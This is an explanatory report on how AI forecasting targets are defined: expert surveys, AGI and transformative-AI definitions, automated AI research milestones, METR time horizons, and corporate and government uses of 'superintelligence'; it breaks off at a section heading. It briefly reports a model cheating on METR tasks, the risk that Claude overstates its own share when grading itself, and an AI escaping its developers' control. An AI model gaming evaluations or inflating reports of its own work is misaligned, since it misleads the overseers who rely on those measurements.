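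The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on the level AI will reach by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves about 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the same levels. The same panel's median expert expects AGI under a demanding definition a decade later than 2040, assuming it comes this century.

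Expectations have risen slightly. Among panelists who also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give a 35% chance to level 9 or above, up from the initial 32% reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Averaging the levels understates how much the highest ones matter. The average is about 8, which is comparable to the internet. But if level 8 counts as 1 unit of impact, level 9 as 10 and level 10 as 100, the experts' probabilities of 35%, 24% and 11% contribute 0.35, 2.4 and 11 units to the expected impact. Level 10 then accounts for about 80% of the total, although the experts consider it unlikely.

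The chance of TAI by 2040 is probably lower than the 35% chance of level 9 or above. Murphy and colleagues give both the Industrial Revolution and the printing press as examples of level 9, and the printing press may not have changed the world enough to meet Karnofsky's threshold for TAI.

People also disagree about which levels existing technologies belong at. Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9, above electricity, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use nuclear weapons as the model for their lowest level, below electricity, because they affected fewer parts of life. Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7, but when Zvi polled his readers, it lost badly to inventions at level 6.

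Zvi also doubts that AI could stop at level 9, because he thinks an AI that important would soon lead to level 10. He considers level 8 almost guaranteed, even if models improve very little. On his view, much of the probability the experts assign to levels 7 and 9 is misplaced. Someone will eventually have to choose a level for 2040, and Murphy and colleagues' general rule for questions without reliable data is to ask the panel for its best estimate on the date in question. The forecasters would then be predicting a later vote of experts, who might be as divided as Silver and Zvi's readers.

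### A narrow system and an unused general one

Two imaginary systems show how these targets differ. The first can only do chemistry. It works with human scientists to discover materials that make energy extremely cheap, and by 2035 world economic growth has risen from 3% to 6% a year. Historians compare it to the steam engine. The second can do all office work as well as a good professional and for less money. Its developer finishes it in 2030, but five years later hardly anyone is using it.

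The second case resembles the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains why this took decades. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new buildings. Motors supplied about half of factory power by 1920, and productivity rose quickly in the following decade.

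Using AI for office work may require similar changes. An insurance company might first give its claims staff an AI assistant, and only years later redesign the process so that most claims never reach a person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that new general-purpose technologies usually need many further inventions before productivity rises. They also think AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because companies can add it to information technology they already have.

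In 2035, the two systems would get these verdicts:

| Target | Chemistry system | Unused office system |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (matches people at most cognitive tasks) | No | Yes |
| TAI, Karnofsky's short definition | Probably | Not yet |
| TAI, Karnofsky's detailed definition | No, because it needed human scientists | Yes, if office work earns over half of all wages |
| TAI, Cotra's definition | No, because growth only doubled | Yes, if full use would raise growth tenfold |
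| Explosive growth | No | Not yet |
| Radically transformative AI | Probably | Yes, if it has the potential |
| PASTA | No | Only if it can also run experiments |
| Artificial capable intelligence | No | Probably |
| Level 9 on Silver's scale | Probably | Not yet |

The chemistry system is the kind of AI Karnofsky wanted to include when he left generality out of his definition. It meets his short definition but fails both growth thresholds, since cheap energy alone can't speed up most of the work in an economy. Measuring TAI by a tenfold rise in growth therefore brings back some of the generality he left out.

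The office system shows that TAI doesn't always come before AGI. Karnofsky intended TAI to be the less restrictive term, and under his detailed definition an AGI would probably qualify as TAI immediately. Under his short definition, though, the world might have AGI for 20 years before it had TAI.

### What the date depends on

A forecast of effects has to include everything that happens between building an AI and changing the world. Suppose the office system becomes available to two countries on the same day. One allows AI to approve loans and diagnose patients, and its companies invest heavily in data centers. The other requires a human signature on every decision. The first might see a transformation in 10 years and the second in 30. If a forecaster moves her median year for TAI from 2045 to 2055, readers can't tell whether she changed her mind about AI or learned of a new law. TAI in the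 short definition belongs to the last of the three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate, so its date is more useful for planning taxes or pensions than for decisions about safety.

The effects may also be hard to recognize when they begin. Over ten years, an economy growing at 1% a year ends up only 9% larger than one growing at 0.1%, so a careful observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have mistaken the faster growth for a run of good harvests. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious within a year or two, but by then the AI would already be in use throughout the economy. Karnofsky's detailed definition can take even longer to apply, because people may need decades to agree on which technology was the main driver. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the Industrial Revolution.

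Open Philanthropy tries to solve this by separating when an effect becomes nearly certain from when it happens. It suggests that by 1810 the Industrial Revolution's eventual effects may have been essentially guaranteed, though most were still to come. Its forecast of at least a 10% chance of TAI by 2036 refers to this earlier moment. That is a better date for safety decisions, but nobody can observe it directly. People in 2036 might not know that the change had become certain, just as people in 1810 could not have known.

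Smaller transformations might give governments time to prepare for a larger one, for example if AI permanently changed one industry and then several. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that a radical transformation could come without smaller ones before it. They count only changes that are practically irreversible, so a regulator who waited for proof of such a transformation would be too late to undo it.

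## Automated AI research as the target

A regulator could watch for AI that can do the work of building better AI, which is one possible cause of a transformation, instead of waiting for proof of the transformation itself. Several forecasters and companies now use this kind of AI as their target in place of AGI. The target is narrower than both AGI and Karnofsky's PASTA, because the AI has to be good at programming and AI research but doesn't need to be good at law or medicine.

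### Why forecast AI research in particular

The main reason to use automated AI research as the target is that it may speed up everything that comes after it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software could plausibly keep progress accelerating even without new hardware. AI that matched accountants at accounting would not have this effect.

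A company can also observe the change internally long before it appears in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability. They think AI companies are best placed to track it because outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals. They suggest that once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plans based on slow progress.

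The acceleration may be smaller than it first appears. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt (2024) imagines AI that helps a company as much as if all its employees worked three times faster. He estimates that two fifths of AI progress comes from software, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel about a quarter of the extra labor's benefit. The rest of AI progress would continue at its usual speed:

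2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) + 3/5 = 1.6

Tripling the speed of the researchers would therefore make AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues instead that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on labor for explicit R&D. If AI did much of that ordinary work, the larger economy could reinvest its output and grow faster. This gives forecasters of wages or growth a reason to choose a broader target, though it doesn't rule out rapid progress inside AI companies.

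### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has "basically" abandoned the term AGI because people define it differently, though it still uses the term loosely for a group of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each milestone a short definition and a more precise test, based on a hypothetical in which the AI arrives in the present day.

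| Milestone | Short definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace an AI developer's entire coding staff | With no human coders and 5% of the developer's computing power, the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete | Is also an automated coder, and has research taste as good as if every researcher at the company were as skilled as the best one |
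| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once |
| Superintelligence | Twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do the same 95% of jobs at that level |

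Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder could carry out any experiment people designed, but might be poor at deciding which experiments were worth running.

The short definition of an automated coder is stricter than the test. Suppose a company's AI would get as much coding done alone as its 1,000 engineers would without AI, but the two together get 50% more done than either alone. The AI passes the test, yet the company has good reason to keep its engineers. In 2026 the project began using a description that matches the test, in which an automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. No company faces that choice in practice, so someone would have to estimate which one a company would keep.

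The automated coder replaced a harder target, the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, which had to be as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and were 30 times as numerous. When the project compared its old and new models in December 2025, it used the superhuman coder as the target for both. With co-author Eli Lifland's median inputs, its forecast arrival moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up its own development less before reaching the milestone.

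The definition of superintelligence requires a scale that can measure "twice as far" above someone. The project uses standard deviations, which measure how far a person is from the middle of a group. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would have to be nine above the median. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so testers would have no human results to compare it with.

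The model's results range from superintelligence within months of full research automation to a much slower process that needs more computing power. In the median case with Lifland's inputs, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings would get faster in 38% of simulations. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence at 30% within one year of an automated coder and 60% within three. So even forecasters who chose this target because it might speed up everything else consider a slower path quite likely.

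### Three versions of TED-AI

TED-AI comes from Greenblatt's 2024 post. He wanted a term for the point when human cognitive labor becomes obsolete, and noted that some people already meant this by "AGI". His definition requires AI to outperform top human experts in virtually all tasks a person could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.

At first he required the AI to cost half as much as the expert. He changed this after realizing that once AI could do experts' work, their wages would probably fall and the price of computing would rise until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other. An AI might then never cost half as much as an expert, however capable it was. He also limits the experts to AI tools available by January 2023, because otherwise an expert could always match the AI by passing every question to it.

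The AI Futures Project's short definition drops the conditions about speed and cost. An AI that matched top experts at everything but cost eight times as much would meet it but not Greenblatt's. The project's test does limit resources, since the AI must be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs with half of the country's AI computing power.

One reader objected that Greenblatt's version of TED-AI could arrive much later than he intended. Some engineers know their own factory's equipment in great detail, and an AI might need a month of their help before it could replace them. Under a strict reading, TED-AI would not arrive until then, even if the AI were already better than people at all the most important tasks. Greenblatt replied that he now means AI that an employer would prefer to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to a job. The project's three months of preparation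 address the same problem differently. Forecasts for TED-AI, like those for AGI, should therefore state which version they use.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's targets

OpenAI announced two research targets in the fall of 2025. According to The Information, they were AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) said the company had reached the first target "according to our measurements". It defines an automated research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such an intern is much less capable than an automated coder. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successes had needed at least one human intervention. This is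 compatible with the definition of an intern, which works under direction, but an AI that needed so much help could not replace a coding staff.

OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, not what they produced, so an agent that spent all night on a failed experiment would raise the figure. The company warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers.

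Kahn describes the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still expects humans to supervise it. Such a system could therefore exist well before a superhuman AI researcher that would make human researchers unnecessary.

Anthropic reports the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI leads a task at AL4, where it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February; over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

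To calculate the share, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the share could be too high, and using a second copy as the grader wouldn't necessarily correct this.

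The share also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, one task after another, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic tests for speed separately, by asking whether AI has produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

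| Target | Reported result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Planned for March 2028 | Nobody yet |
| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Claude |
| Sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress | Not reached by August 2026 | Anthropic |

Whether Anthropic had met Sarma and colleagues' suggested trigger by August depends on what "substantially automated" means. If it means AL4, Anthropic was only about halfway to the 50% threshold, but if AL3 is enough, Anthropic had already passed it by a wide margin.

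Independent judges would need access to the same internal records. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. That would help them check the records, but someone would still have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI.

### METR's time horizon

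The AI Futures Project originally based its dates for the automated coder on time horizons measured by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

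If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people one hour and 50% of tasks that take them six hours, its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is six hours. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model might finish a six-hour task in ten minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs the distinction between human time and model time when it states that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could "work for" at least 16 hours. METR also considered that result near the limit of what it could measure with its existing tasks.

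The project starts with the trend in these horizons and guesses which horizon an automated coder would need. Its model then adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, the number of researchers, and AI's contribution to research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's authors, considers the horizon trend the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it. The people METR timed on longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on shorter ones. Because of how METR fits the curve, a model that improves at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. Longer tasks also cost much more to create and time.

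Greenblatt doubted in 2024 that horizon length would be the key variable. He guessed, very tentatively, that AI that tripled the speed of research labor would match people on tasks of about four hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least four times that long, but in 2026 he privately estimated the speedup at only 1.7x. The two measures of task length aren't identical, but the mismatch shows how hard it is to predict AI's effect on research from its horizon.

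Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, which differ only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, since the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible.

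The highest of these values is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 4.5 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference amounts to over 18 months of progress. A forecaster could therefore move the date by a year and a half by extrapolating from a different value, while assuming the same speed of progress.

### The effect of a shorter required horizon

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that he had cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

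On a steady exponential trend, the effect of the cut is easy to calculate. Growing from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. The time saved is 1.6 times the length of one doubling:

| Time per doubling | Time saved by requiring one year instead of three |
|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's estimate for the period since 2024) | 5 months |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo's new estimate) | 6 months |
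| 5.5 months (his previous estimate) | 9 months |
| 7 months (METR's earlier long-term trend) | 11 months |

At his new doubling time, the cut would explain about a third of the change in his median. The current horizon doesn't affect this result, because the model has to reach a one-year horizon before a three-year one.

The change in doubling time could easily matter more than the change in the required horizon, because it affects every remaining doubling. Suppose the current 80% horizon is two hours, and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then about 11.6 doublings away, which would take about 64 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts this to 46 months, and then lowering the required horizon to one year cuts it to 40.

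Lifland's forecast also suggests that other causes were important. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although, according to the update, only Kokotajlo lowered the requirement. Both men used METR's revised measurements and new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5.

These calculations only approximate the project's model, which doesn't assume a steady exponential in calendar time. The project's researchers think the trend should eventually become superexponential, with each doubling easier than the last. They expect AI to one day outperform people at coding tasks of any length, which would require the horizon to become infinite, and a steady exponential always stays finite.

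In the two-hour example, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches one year after about 26 months and three years after about 28, so lowering the requirement from three years to one saves only about two months. The total time would stay under 40 months, however many doublings were needed. If growth in computing power slowed instead, later doublings would take longer and lowering the requirement would save more time.

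The shape of the trend affected Kokotajlo's forecast far more than this cut did. In December 2025 he calculated that changing the trend from superexponential to exponential would, on its own, delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

The project also runs many simulations with different inputs, and its authors adjust the results using their own judgment, so the exact effect of the cut on Kokotajlo's median can't be calculated from the published medians alone. That would require running the model twice, changing only the required horizon. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long a horizon an AI would need to reach the milestone, while the milestone stayed the same.

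### Forecasts based on coding speed and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead accepted that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, and the one they trust most uses coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

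One way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive is to assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

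The current uplift is hard to measure, and changing it makes a large difference even if his other two estimates stay the same:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees | Fall 2027 |

METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overestimated the benefit. Uplift is still a more natural measure for this target than horizon length, since it is closer to what an automated coder is supposed to do. The required level also matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, would delay the date by only three or four months.

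The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The method therefore requires a guess about how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it.

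Overall, the authors' forecasts moved slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, estimated a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These figures were lower than his model's, which he thought were too confident. As of late November 2026, the August update was the AI Futures Project's latest on timelines.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. Some of the authors had already been assuming this, but the project's supplementary materials had implied that they were allowing for such delays. The new forecasts exclude delays like OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training that summer. Predicting when an automated coder will actually exist therefore also requires an estimate of how long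 companies and governments will delay it.

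## Superintelligence and other names used by companies and governments

Companies and governments also use their own names for the AI they expect, such as "powerful AI" and "personal superintelligence". Some come with testable properties. Others describe a product or a promise, so nobody could tell whether a forecast of them had come true.

### What superintelligence means in research

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess. An AI that only matched people at everything would be AGI under most definitions but wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

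Bostrom describes three ways an AI could be superintelligent. It could think as people do but much faster, it could combine so many minds that together they far outperform any human organization, or it could understand things that people can't, as people understand things that chimpanzees can't. Speed alone could make a large difference, since an AI that thought like a good engineer but 1,000 times as fast would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

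Bostrom doesn't say how far an AI must exceed humans to be superintelligent, or in how many domains it may fall short, so no single observation would show that superintelligence had arrived. The AI Futures Project, which has a milestone of the same name, tries to set the margin by measuring how far the best humans are above the median professional. Most companies that use the word don't try to set a margin.

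### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the term "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* because he found "AGI" imprecise and too closely linked with science fiction and hype. He listed the properties such a system would have, each of which could be checked by observation.

| Property | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | It proves unsolved theorems and writes extremely good novels |
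| Can use whatever a person working remotely uses, such as video, a mouse and the internet | It runs ordinary office software without special connections |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking questions when necessary | It finishes a project of several weeks that nobody had to correct |
| Can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | It runs an experiment in an existing automated laboratory |
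| Its developer can run millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed | The developer's records show enough computing capacity |
| The copies can work separately or together | Many copies divide up one large project and complete it |

Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but said it could take much longer. The table makes it possible to check part of this forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with research tasks of a few hours, so at least those agents were not yet working alone for weeks. Judges would still disagree about what makes a novel extremely good and which fields are relevant.

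The requirement for millions of copies concerns computing capacity more than intelligence. If a developer had a model with all the other properties but enough chips for only 10,000 copies, it would not have powerful AI. A shortage of electricity could therefore delay the arrival of powerful AI.

The target is also more ambitious than its name suggests. A million copies working at ten times human speed, 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do as much work as 42 million full-time employees. Together they might be a superintelligence by Bostrom's account, even if no single copy were better than the best human scientist.

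### Names from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aim of "personal superintelligence" in a letter in July 2025. He described AI that knows its users well and helps them achieve their goals, create things and be better friends to others. The word "personal" indicates whom the AI should serve, but Zuckerberg didn't say how capable it must be, so no observation would show that personal superintelligence had arrived.

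Zuckerberg has since connected the term with a product people can already use. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes him describing Meta's assistant, Muse, as "how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone". This could mean that Muse already is personal superintelligence, which leaves nothing to forecast, or that it is only a step toward it, in which case Meta still has to explain what a later version must do that Muse can't.

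Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed the $1 million test for artificial capable intelligence, now runs Microsoft's AI division. His 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and often specializes in one field. One example is "medical superintelligence", which means expert performance across the full range of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in real clinics.

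The medical example is specific enough to test. Microsoft had already reported that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. But the doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, and diagnosing from a written case differs from diagnosing a patient in a clinic. A fairer test would give the doctors their usual resources and follow real patients.

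"Humanist" superintelligence must stay under control. An AI that outperformed people at everything and then escaped its developers' control would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but would not be humanist. A diagnostic system that stayed under control could count as humanist superintelligence for medicine while falling far short of Bostrom's definition. Either kind could therefore come first, and forecasting the humanist kind partly means forecasting whether safety research will succeed.

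Amazon's term is "useful general intelligence". The word "useful" sets no threshold, since existing software such as spreadsheets is already useful. A forecaster could choose a threshold, such as an Amazon agent completing 95% of a company's purchase orders without help, but would then be predicting when an agent will pass that test, which Amazon's term doesn't specify.

### Executives' doubts about AGI

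Several executives have criticized the word "AGI". Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects some of their remarks. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term". Amodei said he had always disliked it, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it outdated. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "benchmark hacking".

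The article suggests that companies are abandoning the term "AGI" because language models can't reach the goal. That doesn't fit OpenAI's later behavior well, since it returned to the term in September 2026, when it released Astra and suggested that AGI might have arrived. Scholars had also criticized the term as vague for reasons unrelated to any company's progress. Executives may share those reasons, but they also had money at stake.

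### The AGI clause in the Microsoft-OpenAI contract

Under the companies' original arrangement, Microsoft had rights only to technology that OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore gain from announcing AGI early. Microsoft could gain from a later announcement, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" anytime soon.

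According to Gizmodo, leaked documents defined AGI financially, as an AI system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than humanlike understanding, but the reported wording doesn't specify the period over which it is counted. If OpenAI's systems made $15 billion in profit every year, they would meet the definition in the seventh year if profits were cumulative, but never if the full amount had to be earned in a single year. The words "can generate" also make it possible to argue that a system qualifies before it has earned anything.

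Profit is also a poor guide to generality. An AI that only designed best-selling drugs might meet a profit target, while one that could do every office job might miss it if competitors with similar systems drove the price down to the cost of electricity.

The October 2025 terms required an independent panel to verify AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. With the panel, a company with a stake in the decision would no longer make it. But the announcement included no test for the panel to apply, so a forecaster would have had to predict how unnamed experts would interpret "AGI".

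Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their contract again in April 2026. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and an announcement of AGI would not affect the remaining payments between the companies. Anyone who forecast "AGI under the Microsoft contract" in 2024 was predicting a decision by OpenAI's board or a profit figure, and by 2026 neither would have resolved the forecast.

### The US government renames AI

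On September 22, 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His objection was to the word "artificial", which he said made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. "It's not fake. It's actually amazing," he added, as quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*

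A week later Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text. The order requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

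The order justifies the new name by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems, but it defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That includes spam filters and the software banks use to score loan applications.

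The White House said the change was meant to convey what the technology can do. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI and 73% opposed a new data center in their community. Neither explanation involves a new level of capability.

According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order, number 14434, changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. It does require the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days (by November 28), a legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflects the abilities the order describes. The adviser doesn't have to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute.

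Trump has since tried to extend the term beyond the government. In late November he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make it mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC would probably have to go through a formal process to issue a binding rule, and companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech.

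Some companies had already changed their language without a rule. On the fall earnings calls, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk switched to "superintelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept using "AI", according to a CNBC report summarized in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Written documents may differ from the calls, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeats a claim from a Yahoo Finance social media post that all three companies used "SI" in their earnings releases. The article calls this a coordinated shift, but one post is weak evidence of coordination.

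Musk's company SpaceX went furthest by reporting results for a "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*, the segment rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok, and its quarterly revenue was $7.6 billion. The name could mislead an investor who knew only Bostrom's definition into thinking that superintelligence was already SpaceX's largest business.

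### A forecast of superintelligence by 2030

In the same week as Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bills define it as AI that "surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields" or that could destroy humanity or leave it powerless. Neither bill has become law.

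The bills' definition is closer to Bostrom's than the order's is, but it is easier to meet than Bostrom's. "Surpasses" doesn't require a large margin, and "most fields" covers less than "virtually all". A ban on superintelligence could therefore apply to an AI that many people would call AGI. It could also apply to a system with very narrow abilities, if they were dangerous enough.

Four imaginary systems show the differences:

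| System in 2030 | Bostrom | The bills | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | No | Yes |
| An AI slightly better than people in 60% of fields | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that can only design and release deadly viruses | No | Yes, if they could destroy humanity | Yes |
| An AI far better than people in virtually all fields | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster could give three different probabilities of superintelligence by 2030 without changing her beliefs about AI, depending on the definition she used. She might say 20% under Bostrom's definition and 45% under the bills' definition, because more systems would count. Under the order's definition the only sensible answer is 100%, because spam filters meet it and existed long before Trump signed the order.

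A reader who doesn't know which meaning she used could easily misjudge her forecast. If a federal report in 2028 states that most agencies use super intelligence, her 20% will look far too low, although the report may be about software that sorts mail. Averaging her 20% with a colleague's 100% for the official meaning gives 60%, which isn't the probability of either event.

Writing "superintelligence as defined by the US government" into a forecasting question would make the question less clear, because the official definition may change before 2030. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced systems, a system that had counted as superintelligence under the old one might no longer count. The question should instead quote the definition in full and give its date.

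## How survey forecasts change with the wording of the target

Quoting a definition in full tells readers what a forecast is about, but two questions about nearly the same event can still get very different answers. Surveys of AI researchers are a good way to measure the effect of wording, because organizers can randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. If the groups then give very different dates, the wording is probably the reason.

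### Every task and every occupation

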